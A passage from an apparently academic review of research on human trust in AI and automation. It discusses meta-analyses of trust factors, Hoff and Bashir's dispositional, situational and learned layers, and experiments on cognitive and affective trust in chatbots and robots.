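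The size of an experimental effect also depends on how large a difference the experimenters create. Suppose trust rises by 5 points for every 10 percentage points of reliability, and the standard deviation of trust is 20 points. An experiment comparing a robot that is right 90% of the time with one that is right 60% of the time will produce a standardized difference of 0.75. If the weaker robot is right 80% of the time, the difference will be 0.25, even though reliability matters equally to the participants in both experiments.

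Likewise, performance might rank above appearance only because experimenters made their robots differ more in performance. Meta-analysts could avoid this problem by pooling the change in trust per percentage point of reliability, but they would need studies that report reliability in comparable terms, and there is no such unit for how human a robot looks.

### Age and gender compared with attitudes

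The small average effects of personal factors in the early analyses may have come from combining very different factors. In Yu's analysis, age, gender and education had almost no correlation with trust in AI (between −0.01 and 0.04). Agreeableness and emotional stability correlated weakly, at about 0.1. Propensity to trust and attitude toward AI each correlated at 0.25, and attitude toward technology in general correlated at 0.65.

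Age therefore barely predicts how much a user will trust an AI system. Attitude toward technology predicts trust much better, but this relationship explains less than its size suggests, because liking technology and trusting an AI system are similar opinions. The figure for propensity to trust is more useful to theory, because the 1995 model predicts that effect and Hoff and Bashir's 2015 review treats such dispositions as a separate layer of trust.

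Some personal factors seem to matter more for some kinds of AI than for others. Experience with AI correlated with trust at 0.39 for chatbots and other virtual agents, but at 0.09 for AI embedded in other products without a face or identity. People with more experience may have learned what chatbots do well, or people who trust chatbots may use them more. Yu's search ended in April 2023, about five months after ChatGPT's release, and Atf and Lewis focused on AI that does not generate content, so their figures are mostly about older systems.

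### Popular factors and strong ones

The number of studies that examine a factor can be a misleading guide to how much that factor matters for trust, as Yu's figures show. The last column gives the range that should contain the middle 80% of true correlations across settings.

| Factor | Studies | Pooled correlation with trust | Middle 80% of true correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 68 | 0.24 | −0.09 to 0.56 |
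| Transparency | 66 | 0.26 | 0.01 to 0.51 |
| Anthropomorphism | 27 | 0.32 | 0.00 to 0.64 |
| Age | 22 | −0.01 | −0.14 to 0.12 |
| Propensity to trust | 12 | 0.25 | −0.09 to 0.58 |
| Social influence | 9 | 0.57 | 0.44 to 0.71 |
| Attitude toward technology | 8 | 0.65 | 0.18 to 1.11 |

The correlations suggest that social influence, the belief that people one cares about think one should use the AI, matters more than age. A simple count would make age more than twice as important as social influence, and would rank performance and transparency highest.

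Researchers have many reasons to study a factor besides how strongly it is related to trust. Some factors are easy to study. Age is easy to ask about, and an experimenter can quickly change an AI system's accuracy. Funding also affects what researchers study. From 2017 to 2021, the US defence research agency DARPA ran a programme to develop explainable AI that users could trust appropriately, and according to Atf and Lewis it led to a surge of research on making AI decisions more transparent.

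The largest correlations should also be treated with caution, because they come from few studies. The results of the eight studies on attitude toward technology varied so much that the usual formula gives a range extending to 1.11, although no correlation can exceed 1. The range for performance includes negative values even though it draws on 68 studies. If the true correlations are normally distributed, about one in six is negative, which means that in some settings better performance goes with less trust. The average of 0.24 summarizes the literature as a whole but is a poor guide to how closely performance and trust will be related for a particular system.

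### More trust or better trust

Atf and Lewis found a correlation of 0.20 between explainability and trust, so explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. They estimated that 78% of the variation between the studies' results reflected real differences rather than chance. Based on their figures, the true correlation in a new study could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.38.

The meta-analysis excluded studies that did not report the necessary statistics, yet it describes 30 of its 90 studies as assessing trust through interviews, observation and other qualitative methods. It is unclear how those 30 studies produced correlations.

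Explanations can be useful even when their average effect on trust is weak. Suppose an explanation raises people's trust in an AI system's correct answers by 10 points and lowers their trust in wrong ones by 10. If half the answers are wrong, the average effect on trust is zero, although calibration has improved considerably. An explanation that made every answer sound convincing would have a larger average effect and do more harm. Atf and Lewis quote a similar argument from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, who wrote that interpretable models can create distrust as well as trust, and let users decide which is appropriate.

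The same problem affects every figure in these meta-analyses, because they pool the amount of trust and not its calibration. Yu found four results on how trust in AI relates to people's performance on a task they did with it. The pooled correlation was −0.38, so people who trusted the AI more tended to do worse. The results came from only two articles, and in one of them the participants with more trust relied more on the AI's wrong predictions. The correlation may therefore not apply to AI that is usually right, but it is a reason not to treat higher trust as the goal.

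Kaplan and colleagues wrote that designers could use the findings to build systems that elicit more or less trust, as required. In *Trust in AI*, a talk at a US National Academies workshop, Hancock (2021) pointed out that someone could also use the model to increase trust in malevolent systems. He called the rigorous research on trust in AI "threadbare", with teamwork and context perhaps the least studied.

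### Missing results and mixed measures

If journals tend to reject studies that find no effect, a meta-analysis of published studies will overestimate the effects. To check for this, researchers draw a funnel plot, which shows each study's result against its precision. Small studies' results scatter widely and large studies' results cluster together, so the plot should look like a symmetrical funnel. If small studies with weak results are missing, one corner of the funnel will be empty.

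Atf and Lewis judged their plots symmetrical, as did Yu. Yu also calculated that more than 1.3 million unpublished studies with no effect would be needed to make the overall result statistically insignificant. That number only helps to rule out a true average of zero, and the published average could still be much too high. Yu's overall test also combined the effects of very different factors, such as age and transparency, though Yu tested them separately as well.

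Yu's exclusions are a greater concern. The analysis included 104 articles but left out 67 others because they did not report enough information to calculate an effect. If researchers are less likely to report full figures for nonsignificant results, the pooled correlations are too high.

The studies also measured different things under the name of trust. In 2011, nearly all the robot studies used a questionnaire that participants answered once, after an interaction. McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues, in *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, point out that robot researchers often define trust as making oneself vulnerable but overlook the role of vulnerability. Yu's studies included ratings of trust as an attitude, stated intentions, and behaviour such as following advice.

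Correlations sometimes differed depending on whether trust was measured as an attitude or as behaviour. Performance correlated at 0.28 with attitudes but at 0.14 with behaviour. Older people reported slightly less trust in AI than younger people (−0.06) but showed slightly more in their behaviour (0.13). Whether an AI or a person did the task was weakly related to attitudes (0.07) but strongly related to behaviour (0.47). Yu's formal tests found no significant differences between the kinds of measure, perhaps because some groups had so few studies. Still, one would expect this pattern from Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance.

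### Which models the averages can test

Lewis, Sycara and Walker argued in *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* that a model of trust is useful only if trust depends on something besides a machine's performance. Otherwise, performance alone would predict reliance, and researchers would not need to measure trust. They noted that most evidence for other influences consisted of correlations between questionnaire answers and use.

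The meta-analyses provide somewhat better evidence. In the eight experiments on robot attributes that Hancock and colleagues pooled in 2011, the attributes changed trust by 0.47 standard deviations on average. This counts against the view that trust depends only on performance, but it supports all the main models about equally because they all allow for other influences.

The 1995 model predicts more specifically that ability, benevolence and integrity each contribute to trust when the other two are held constant. Yu pooled correlations with trust for each perceived quality and found 0.70 for ability, 0.27 for benevolence and 0.20 for integrity. Ability has the closest link with trust, but separate correlations cannot test the model's prediction. If ratings of ability and integrity correlated at 0.29, integrity would add nothing to a prediction from ability alone (0.70 × 0.29 is about 0.20).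 In Choung and colleagues' national survey, trust in a technology's competence and trust in its character correlated at 0.75. Combining that figure with Yu's averages would imply that integrity strongly reduces trust when ability stays the same. It is more likely that the averages come from studies too different to combine in this way.

In the 1995 model, perceived risk affects whether people act on their trust, not how much they trust. The pooled correlation between the risk of a task and trust in AI was 0.03, which fits the model. However, the middle 80% of true correlations ran from −0.23 to 0.29, so risk may raise trust in some settings and lower it in others, which the model does not predict.

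Muir's stages and the inertia of trust describe change over time, so a single rating from each participant cannot test them. Lee and Moray's rule concerns the difference between trust and self-confidence in the same person, which is lost when researchers pool the two separately. The categories of person, machine and surroundings do not distinguish between the models either, because every model includes all three.

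A useful meta-analysis for Lee and See's model would compare performance, process and purpose as sources of trust. The NASA report *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* is one of the few to pool results by these dimensions, but it relates them to how much people look at the automation, which is more a consequence of trust than a source of it. A better test of the model's predictions would group experiments by the kind of information participants received and pool their first and later trust ratings separately.

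## Hoff and Bashir's three layers, 2015

The meta-analyses sorted influences on trust by whether they come from the person, the machine or the surroundings, while Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir sorted them by how trust varies. They described three layers. Dispositional trust varies between people, some of whom are more ready than others to trust any machine. Situational trust varies between occasions, so the same person may trust a machine more at one time than at another. Learned trust changes as people find out more about the machine.

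### Sorting 127 studies

Hoff and Bashir first presented their work at a computing conference in *A theoretical model for trust in automated systems* (2013). The full version (2015) is a systematic review of research from January 2002 to June 2013, and shares its main title, *Trust in automation*, with Lee and See's paper. Hoff and Bashir included only experiments in which people used an automated system to achieve a goal, and which measured how trust, or behaviour related to trust, varied with another factor. They found 101 papers containing 127 eligible studies. Because they accepted measures of behaviour in place of trust ratings, some of the evidence concerns reliance more directly than trust.

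The three layers are better understood as a way of organizing the studies Hoff and Bashir reviewed than as a discovery from those studies. They wrote that their analysis had revealed the layers, but *Trust in automated vehicles*, a review of research on drivers, credits the same three first to Marsh and Dibben.

Pak, Rovira and colleagues (2016), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust?*, reprint Hoff and Bashir's counts of what the 127 studies covered. The largest group, 31 studies, tested aids for telling friend from foe in combat. Another 25 tested general decision aids, 24 aids for monitoring equipment and handling faults, and 11 detectors for weapons in luggage. In 95 of the studies, the automation recommended or selected a decision. Only eight looked at the effects of age. The model is meant for automation in general, but most of its evidence therefore comes from people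 accepting or rejecting a machine's recommendation or decision in military, security or industrial tasks.

### What each layer contains

Dispositional trust is a person's tendency to trust automation, whatever the system or circumstances. It resembles propensity to trust in the 1995 organizational model, but concerns machines. Hoff and Bashir traced it to culture, age, gender and personality.

Situational trust depends on the occasion. External conditions include task difficulty, workload and perceived risk. Internal conditions are temporary or specific to the task, such as mood and self-confidence. In this model, self-confidence is one of many influences on trust, whereas Lee and Moray treated it as a separate factor that competes with trust.

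Learned trust comes from what a person knows about the particular system. *Initial* learned trust is based on what she knows before using the system, such as the brand's reputation or her experience with similar products. *Dynamic* learned trust changes during use, mainly in response to how well she thinks the system performs. It also depends on when errors occur and how hard they are to deal with. Jieun Lee cites a study in which an error early in the interaction reduced both trust and use.

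Design features such as appearance and transparency have an indirect role. In Jieun Lee's account of the model, they shape how reliable, dependable or useful the system seems, and these impressions then shape dynamic learned trust:

design features → perceived performance → dynamic learned trust → reliance

### A first week with a chatbot

Suppose a bookkeeper starts using a chatbot at work and rates her trust in it from 0 to 10.

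| Day | What happens | Trust | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | She has not heard of this chatbot, but she usually trusts new technology | 6 | Dispositional |
| Monday, before use | A colleague tells her that it makes things up | 5 | Initial learned |
| Monday, after use | It drafts ten good emails | 7 | Dynamic learned |
| Tuesday | She asks about a tax rule, and a mistake could mean a fine | 5 | Situational (external) |
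| Wednesday | She goes back to emails | 7 | Situational (the risk has gone) |
| Thursday | She discovers that the tax rule does not exist | 4 | Dynamic learned |
| Friday | A new version links to its sources, and she finds that its answers match them | 5 | Dynamic learned, through a design feature |
| Saturday | She is tired and irritable | 4 | Situational (internal) |

Her trust falls by two points on Tuesday and three on Thursday, but only Tuesday's fall reverses when the circumstances change. She goes back to 7 on Wednesday without needing new evidence. After Thursday, a return to safe tasks might restore some of her trust, but she has learned something new about the chatbot.

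On Saturday she may use the chatbot more than usual because she is too tired to write her own emails. Her reliance has gone up even though her trust has gone down, so a researcher with only her usage log would wrongly conclude that her trust had risen.

Friday's change fits the model because the links led her to think the answers were more accurate. If the links had raised her trust only by looking scholarly, without changing how accurate she thought the chatbot was, the design feature would have affected trust by a route the model does not include.

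### Predictions and labels

If that last point is right, a new design should change trust only as far as it changes perceived performance. In the experiment with the fictional chatbot Conversea, personalization raised perceived ability but not trust, which is some evidence against the link from perceived performance to trust.

Hoff and Bashir expected dispositional trust to have its greatest influence before a person interacts with the automation, according to *Do you still trust me?* (Gibson, Alarcon and colleagues, 2020). Once the person has evidence about a particular machine, their general opinion of machines should matter less.

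Hoff and Bashir also identified conditions in the environment that can strengthen or weaken the link between trust and reliance. Lee and See had already expected trust to matter most when people cannot fully understand a system. A person who uses a chatbot to translate a contract into a language she cannot read has little besides trust to guide her. The link should be weaker when people have no choice about using a system, or when they will find out at once whether it has worked. A computer science student interviewed for *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* did not need to trust the chatbot to try it on his code. He was happy to let it debug "because either it gets it right or I still have the bug".

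Researchers have not settled how closely people's stated trust matches their use of automation in demanding work. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) describe the match as unclear for pilots in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, a US Army report.

The model mostly classifies the factors that affect trust. It places workload in the situational layer, for example, but does not predict whether a heavier workload will raise or lower trust, or by how much. The same is true of age, mood and most of the other factors.

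### Does disposition fade?

The prediction about timing has had the most direct tests. According to Gibson and colleagues, Merritt and Ilgen found in 2008 that dispositional trust influenced how trustworthy people considered an automated system before using it, but not after extended exposure. *Trusting Robocop* (2019) gives the same explanation as Mayer and colleagues, that propensity matters most when people have little other information.

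Miller, Kraus and colleagues (2021), in *More Than a Feeling*, studied 28 people meeting a humanoid household robot for the first time. The participants watched a demonstration and rated their trust. The robot, which an operator was secretly steering, then drove toward them twice, and they said "stop" when they began to feel uncomfortable. They rated their trust again after each approach. The table shows how those ratings correlated with three things measured beforehand.

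| Measured beforehand | Trust before the robot approached | Trust after the first approach | Trust after the second approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity to trust automation | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Negative attitude toward robots | −0.47 | −0.58 | −0.57 |
| Anxiety at that moment | −0.59 | −0.36 | −0.31 |

The effect of propensity to trust faded, as the model predicts, and so did the effect of anxiety, a passing state. But with so few people, declines of this size are at best borderline statistically significant. The robot's second approach also came immediately after the first, so "later" here means a few minutes. Average trust rose from 5.10 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale over the session, although the robot had only driven up to people and stopped.

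Attitude toward robots is harder to fit into the model because its influence did not fade. Miller and colleagues treated it as a disposition. If that is right, at least one disposition still influences trust after people have met the robot. But a dislike of robots might also come from news stories or a bad experience with a robot vacuum, which would make it part of initial learned trust. The model's prediction about when this attitude affects trust therefore depends partly on which layer a researcher assigns it to.

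Gibson and colleagues found a different pattern in a game with real money. Each of their 49 participants lent money to a "runner", either a person or a small humanoid robot. The runner collected boxes in a virtual maze and promised to return the loan with a share of the earnings. The runner kept the promise for three rounds, returned too little in the next two, and paid in full in the last. Participants rated their trust once per round.

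Participants' scores on a propensity-to-trust questionnaire predicted how they reacted to being cheated, but not how much they trusted the runner at the start. After the first broken promise, trust fell by about 1.06 points on average, and by about half a point less for each extra point of propensity. Disposition therefore seemed to matter later but not at the start, the reverse of what Hoff and Bashir expected.

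Both patterns would make sense if disposition matters whenever the evidence is thin or ambiguous. A newcomer has no evidence, and a participant who has just received too little money after three honest rounds must decide whether the runner is a cheat or had one bad round. Her propensity to trust could affect which she concludes.

However, the game only weakly supports this idea. The effect only just reached significance, and Gibson and colleagues tested about 20 effects, so it could easily have appeared by chance. A second questionnaire about general trust showed no effect. Both questionnaires asked about trust in people, such as sales staff, but half the participants were dealing with a robot.

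Dynamic learned trust has better support. In *The more you know*, Kraus and colleagues (2019) measured trust repeatedly during an automated drive in two driving-simulator experiments. Jieun Lee reports that trust kept rising while the automation worked, and that a request that the driver take over lowered it only briefly. This agrees with earlier experiments on pumps and memory aids, but nearly every model of trust predicts that trust will follow performance.

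### Workload, risk and domain

Hoff and Bashir placed workload and perceived risk together in the situational layer, but the two can affect trust differently. In the convoy experiment by Pearson and colleagues, higher perceived risk was associated with more trust in the intelligence officer, while a heavier workload was associated with less trust in the map. Pearson and colleagues suggest that deciding whether to trust an automated tool takes effort that a busy person may not think worthwhile.

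They also cite an experiment from 2004 in which people with a heavier workload relied on automation *more*. Both results can be true, since a busy person may have no time to assess a tool or to do without it, so she trusts it less but uses it more, like the bookkeeper on Saturday. Hoff and Bashir's model can accommodate this because circumstances affect both trust and the link from trust to reliance, but it could have accommodated the opposite results just as easily.

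Propensity to trust predicted trust in the officer more strongly than it predicted trust in the map (regression coefficients of 0.50 and 0.33). This is unsurprising, because the questionnaire included statements such as "I believe in human goodness".

Pak and colleagues studied product type, a factor they thought earlier models included only implicitly. Military cadets, students and older adults read 16 short stories about automation in consumer electronics, banking, transport and health. The stories also varied in whether the automation was reliable and whether it gave information or acted on a decision. In one, a pacemaker correctly adjusts a woman's heart rate as she reads or exercises. In another, a rancher's weather radio warns him about a storm more than 500 miles away.

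Trust depended on the combination of domain, reliability, what the automation did and who was reading. The effect of reliability, for example, varied by group and kind of product. This is a problem for estimating each layer separately and adding up the results. But participants judged stories about other people's machines, so the experiment shows more about what they expected than about what they would learn from use.

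### Students and ChatGPT

*What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* adopts Hoff and Bashir's view that trust changes with context and experience, and applies it to 115 students at the University of Edinburgh. Students' field and level of study made no significant difference to their trust. Those who used ChatGPT more than once a week trusted it more than those who used it less often (3.43 compared with 2.85 out of 5). Those who said they understood how language models work trusted it slightly less than the others (3.06 compared with 3.35).

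Trust also varied by task, averaging 3.05 for summarizing and 3.01 for coding, but 2.19 for finding sources. That gap is larger than the one between frequent and infrequent users, which suggests that a single rating of trust in "ChatGPT" conceals considerable differences between tasks.

These results loosely fit the layers but do not test them. Field and level of study are not among Hoff and Bashir's dispositional factors, and the survey did not measure propensity to trust, so it cannot show that disposition is unimportant. Frequent use may build trust or result from it.

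The interviews are more helpful on change over time. One postgraduate began to trust ChatGPT for gathering information, then looked up the references it had given him and found that they did not exist. Another student came to trust it more because he had checked its answers and found them "accurate or close enough". Both are examples of dynamic learned trust, which fell in the first case and rose in the second. Four interviews can illustrate this layer, but they are too few to show how common either change is.

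*What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026), an analysis of app-store reviews, introduces the three layers as background. It points out that surveys tend to recruit people already interested in AI and may miss casual or frustrated users. Reviews can reach some of those users, though people who write reviews aren't a random sample either. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) doesn't use the vocabulary of layers, and it classifies people instead of causes of trust. It sorts users in China and the United States into groups with different patterns of trust, and relates the groups to their members' culture, psychological characteristics and use of AI. A person's pattern may have come from any of the layers.

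### A list is not a design

Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw, who study how people and machines work together, have objected that designers can't work out what to do from lists of factors. For example, someone designing a chatbot for pharmacists would learn from the three layers that trust may depend on the pharmacists' age, their mood, the queue at the counter, the company's reputation and the chatbot's transparency. She can't change the first three, and although she can make the chatbot more transparent, she can't learn from the list what to reveal, or whether the pharmacists currently trust it too much or too little.

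The objection is strong but not quite complete. Hoff and Bashir also made design recommendations, and the path from design features through perceived performance gives the designer something to check. If pharmacists find a new display attractive but don't get better at judging when the chatbot is right, the designer has not improved their calibration.

A classification can be useful to researchers even when it does little for designers. Hoff and Bashir counted the studies under each heading and showed how few had looked at age, culture or consumer products. Pak and colleagues designed their experiment to fill those gaps. The layers can also explain why studies disagree. If one team measures trust on first contact and another after a month, they may reach different conclusions about how personality affects trust without either being wrong.

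However, there are so many factors that any two studies will differ in at least one, and a researcher can always cite that difference afterwards to explain why the studies' results conflict. The explanation is useful only if someone then tests it by deliberately varying that factor. Miller and colleagues took a step toward such a test by measuring early and later trust in the same people.

### When the machine changes with the user

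The overlap between the layers predates chatbots. *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation* (2021) describes the three layers as "not completely separable". Jieun Lee objects that dispositions also shape how dependable a system seems, and those impressions are supposed to produce dynamic learned trust. Miller and colleagues found that the dispositional and situational layers overlap. People with a low propensity to trust felt more anxious about the robot, and their anxiety statistically accounted for their lower initial trust. *Remotely seeing is believing*, a study of how people come to trust machines they watch from a distance, notes that long experience can alter dispositional trust too. What a person learns from one chatbot may therefore become part of her disposition toward the next.

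An experimenter can still separate the three layers reasonably well when the machine is fixed. She gives the same pump controller to many people, under light and heavy workloads, over several weeks. Differences between people that persist under every condition are dispositional, changes that reverse with the workload are situational, and lasting changes that follow the controller's successes and failures are learned. This method depends on the controller behaving the same way for everyone.

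A chatbot that adapts to its user does not meet that condition. Suppose a trusting user tells a chatbot about her medical history, and it answers 90% of her questions correctly. A wary user leaves out the details and gets correct answers 70% of the time. After a month, each user's trust roughly matches the accuracy that user has experienced. An analysis that controlled for this accuracy would find no effect of disposition and attribute the whole difference in trust to learning. But the difference began with the users' dispositions, which affected how much they told the chatbot and therefore how accurate its answers were.

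Situational and learned trust are also hard to tell apart when one product does many jobs. The Edinburgh students may have trusted ChatGPT less for finding sources because a false reference could get them into trouble, which would be situational trust. Or they may have already found false references in its answers, which would be learned trust. Hoff and Bashir's distinction works best when the machine performs the same way as the situation changes, but a chatbot's accuracy can change with the task.

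Researchers can restore the separation by switching off a chatbot's memory, using the same version throughout and choosing tasks on which it is equally accurate. But the chatbot they study would then be more like the pump than the product people use.

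## Cognitive and affective trust in conversational AI

In Hoff and Bashir's model, repeated experience of either correct or kind answers could build learned trust. Some researchers think the two build different kinds of trust. Cognitive trust rests on judged competence and reliability, while affective trust rests on feelings of care and closeness. Few people needed this distinction for machines such as pumps, but they may need it for chatbots, which people ask for relationship advice as well as tax rules.

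### Managers and their colleagues

The distinction between cognitive and affective trust comes from research on people. McAllister (1995), in *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations*, surveyed 194 managers and professionals about particular colleagues. He asked each person he recruited to nominate one colleague they worked well with and one they worked with less well, so the 175 pairs he analysed did not all work well together.

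McAllister's statements about cognitive trust concerned a colleague's track record, professionalism and reputation. Those about affective trust included one that both people would "feel a sense of loss" if one of them transferred. By affective trust, McAllister meant a relationship of mutual care, which most people would not claim to have with a chatbot.

Cognitive and affective trust correlated at 0.63. McAllister explained this by arguing that cognitive trust usually comes first. A favour from a careless colleague may look like an attempt to win approval, but the same favour from a reliable one looks like kindness. He could not test whether liking a colleague also makes that colleague seem more competent, because the test required a variable that affected cognitive trust without directly affecting affective trust, and he found none.

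The study was weakest at predicting managers' cognitive trust. Colleagues' reports of their own reliability correlated with it at only 0.06, perhaps because nearly everyone claimed to be reliable (the average was 6.22 out of 7). Professional qualifications and a shared ethnic background did not predict it either. Affective trust was easier to predict, and was higher when two people had frequent contact and when the colleague reported taking a personal interest in others' problems.

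McAllister also expected affective trust to persist after the conditions that produced it had changed. Once a manager is sure that a colleague cares about her, she may excuse mistakes that she would previously have held against him.

### From colleagues to software

Komiak and Benbasat (2006), in *The Effects of Personalization and Familiarity on Trust and Adoption*, applied the distinction to recommendation agents, programs that suggest products to online shoppers. Cognitive trust was linked only indirectly, through emotional trust, to shoppers' intentions to let the agent choose for them. It was linked both directly and through emotional trust to their intentions to use the agent for advice. A shopper may therefore think a program is good at recommending cameras but not let it buy one for her until she feels comfortable doing so.

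Komiak and Benbasat defined emotional trust as feeling secure and comfortable about relying on the agent. This definition is less demanding than McAllister's, since a passenger can feel comfortable in a lift without feeling close to it. Studies that use one definition or the other therefore do not always measure the same thing.

Ella Glikson and Anita Woolley's 2020 review of about two decades of experiments did most to bring the distinction between cognitive and emotional trust to AI. It separated robots, virtual agents (which have a face, voice or other identity but no body) and embedded AI, which works unseen inside another product such as a search engine. Glikson and Woolley linked cognitive trust to an AI system's reliability, transparency and physical presence, and emotional trust especially to humanlike qualities. They also linked cognitive trust, which is supposedly unsocial, to social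 "immediacy behaviours", such as responding attentively to a person.

The evidence for the usual predictions about cognitive and affective trust is patchy. These predictions are that reliability and transparency build cognitive trust, while warmth, responsiveness and a humanlike form build affective trust. Cognitive trust should then lead people to act on a system's answers, and affective trust should lead them to confide in it and forgive its errors. According to *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026), research has shown that humanlike design can benefit both kinds of trust, but not how its effects on the two differ.

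### Changing warmth and competence separately

The best way to test these predictions is to vary a chatbot's warmth and competence independently. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) did this with Google's Gemini 2.0 in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*. Their instructions set warmth and competence each to a minimal, medium or maximal level, which gave nine versions of the chatbot. The 58 participants, mostly students, each talked to every version about biology, history, a healthy lifestyle or relationships, and rated each version on seven-point scales.

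| Rating | Change from minimal to maximal competence | Change from minimal to maximal warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | +2.31 | +0.60 |
| Usefulness | +3.02 | +0.53 |
| Closeness | +0.41 | +0.76 |
| Human-likeness | Not significant | +1.31 |
| Judged competence | +2.97 | +0.40 |
| Judged warmth | +0.86 | +2.83 |

Competence mattered almost four times as much to trust as warmth did. The comparison is fair because the instructions changed perceived competence and warmth by nearly the same amount. Most of the gains came between the minimal and medium levels, so making an already friendly chatbot even friendlier should add little trust.

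The last two rows show how the two impressions leak into each other. A warmer chatbot seemed slightly more competent, and a more competent one seemed noticeably warmer. Suppose the instructions affected trust only through these two impressions. If trust rises by *a* for each point of judged competence and by *b* for each point of judged warmth, then:

2.31 = 2.97*a* + 0.86*b*

0.60 = 0.40*a* + 2.83*b*

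The solution is *a* = 0.75 and *b* = 0.11. Of the 0.60 points of trust that warmth added, about half (0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30) came from making the chatbot seem more competent. This rough estimate suggests that warmth affects trust partly by changing what people think the chatbot can do.

Another 57 participants talked to versions that differed in empathy. When the chatbot appeared to understand what a user was thinking or feeling, trust rose by 0.50 points. When it appeared to share the user's feelings, people felt closer to it (by 0.27 points) but did not trust it more. Kadambi and colleagues asked about trust in general and did not measure cognitive and affective trust separately.

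Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, measured both cognitive and affective trust. They had 80 students take turns with a robot dog to search a yard for cubes that would help them decipher a code. A researcher secretly steered the dog, which either found useful cubes or mostly failed. The dog also either followed the student around and reacted to what the student found, or kept its distance.

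Affective trust depended only on attentiveness, averaging 3.5 out of 7 with the attentive dog and 2.4 with the distant one. Cognitive trust depended on both attentiveness and competence. Students trusted a competent dog's abilities whether or not it was attentive. They trusted an incompetent dog about as much if it was attentive, but much less if it was not. One student said he trusted the dog because "it made me feel that I could count on it", not because it was always right.

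The students then solved nine visual puzzles after seeing the dog's suggested answers, five of which were wrong. Those who had worked with the incompetent but attentive dog copied its wrong answers more often than those whose dog had been incompetent and distant, though the difference was only borderline significant. The theory predicts this tolerance of error, which did not help the participants, as with de Visser's humanlike advisers.

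However, the attentive dog may have shown competence as well as a pleasant manner. It did a "happy dance" when a student found a useful cube and shook its head at a useless one, so it appeared to know which was which. The incompetent dog was supposed to lack that skill. One student said, "It sensed me, it shows how sophisticated it is," which was a reasonable inference from the dog's behavior. A dog that danced at random would better test the effect of manner alone.

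In Kadambi's experiment, by contrast, warmth showed no sign of mattering more when the chatbot was incompetent. Perhaps people see a failed search by a robot in training as an honest mistake, but have little patience with a warm chatbot that cannot explain photosynthesis.

### Feeling as a route to trust

Lee and See also used the word "affective", but for something else. In their model, the affective route is one way in which information becomes trust. McAllister's affective trust is a kind of trust that a person ends up with. Either kind could come about by either route, as in these examples of a user and her chatbot:

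| | She trusts its competence | She feels that it cares about her |
|---|---|---|
| By reasoning | She checks ten answers and finds them correct | She notices that it asks about her sick mother and concludes that it must care |
| By feeling | A calm, polished answer reassures her | Its kind tone makes her feel less alone |

When a polished answer makes a user feel that a chatbot is competent, Lee and See would call her response affective because a feeling produced it, but McAllister would call the resulting trust cognitive because it concerns competence. A researcher who finds that a warm tone raises trust in a chatbot's accuracy therefore has evidence for Lee and See's affective route, but not yet for affective trust as a separate kind of trust. The same is true of the robot dog's effect on cognitive trust.

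### What each kind of trust predicts

If affective trust matters in its own right, it should predict behaviour among people whose cognitive trust is the same. McAllister's correlations allow a rough check for trust between colleagues. How much managers helped a colleague with his work correlated at 0.48 with their affective trust in him and at 0.19 with their cognitive trust. Since the two kinds of trust correlated at 0.63, the effect of affective trust with cognitive trust held constant is:

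(0.48 − 0.19 × 0.63) ÷ (1 − 0.63²) = 0.60

The same calculation for cognitive trust gives −0.19. Managers therefore gave more help to colleagues they felt close to and, if anything, slightly less to those they merely thought competent, presumably because those colleagues needed less. The managers reported both their own feelings and the help they gave, so 0.60 is probably too high, but only a great deal of exaggeration could produce the whole difference between the two kinds of trust.

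Helping a colleague is very different from following a chatbot's advice. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) had 407 people in the UK read about a fictional city's plan for flood barriers. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. Participants approved or rejected this budget, talked to an AI assistant that argued the experts were exaggerating, and then decided again. Some versions of the assistant were warm, with greetings, praise and emojis, and some explained the arguments in terms of the participant's job or hobbies.

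More than half of the people who had first approved the budget now rejected it, whichever version they encountered. When the analysis included both kinds of trust, trust in the assistant's competence predicted siding with it (a coefficient of 0.21), but emotional trust, as Komiak and Benbasat define it, did not.

Yazan and colleagues measured persuasion by how far confidence in the experts fell. Trust in competence predicted more persuasion (0.20) and emotional trust predicted less (−0.20), but the two kinds of trust correlated at about 0.77. If the control variables are left out of the calculation, each kind of trust on its own would correlate only weakly with persuasion (about 0.04 for trust in competence and −0.05 for emotional trust). The difference between them predicted persuasion, but accounted for only about 2% of the variation. The result is therefore weak evidence that feeling comfortable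 with a chatbot protects people from its arguments.

The overlap also makes each coefficient's margin of error about 60% wider, so the study could have missed a modest effect of emotional trust on decisions. As in Patton's experiment, participants rated their trust only after deciding. The warm version did not raise either kind of trust, possibly because participants already found the neutral version fairly warm (4.49 out of 7).

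Affective trust may matter more for what people reveal than for whose advice they follow. In *Effects of Cognition-based and Affect-based Trust Attitudes on Trust Intentions*, a study of trust at work, high cognitive trust could mostly make up for low affective trust when people considered relying on someone, but not when they considered disclosing something. This makes sense, since a person can let a competent colleague she dislikes handle her accounts but will not tell him about her divorce. It is less clear whether this holds for chatbots, because a user might confide in one because it is not a person and cannot gossip.

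When cognitive trust is held constant, there is good evidence that affective trust predicts how people treat their colleagues, but little evidence that it predicts whether they follow a chatbot's advice. Komiak and Benbasat's result suggests that affective trust does matter for following advice, but they measured only stated intentions to delegate a purchase, and their measure of affective trust, comfort with delegating, is close to willingness to delegate.

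### Companion chatbots

Companies design companion chatbots for friendship, romance or emotional support. *CompanionSim* (2026) reports how companion-like behaviour affected trust in a US sample that rated simulated chatbots. Among women, it lowered affective trust (a coefficient of −0.10) and lowered cognitive trust slightly more (−0.16). Older participants also had less cognitive trust in such chatbots (−0.19). Men and younger participants showed no significant effect. These results are almost the opposite of the theory's prediction that companion-like behaviour will raise affective trust and have less effect on cognitive trust.

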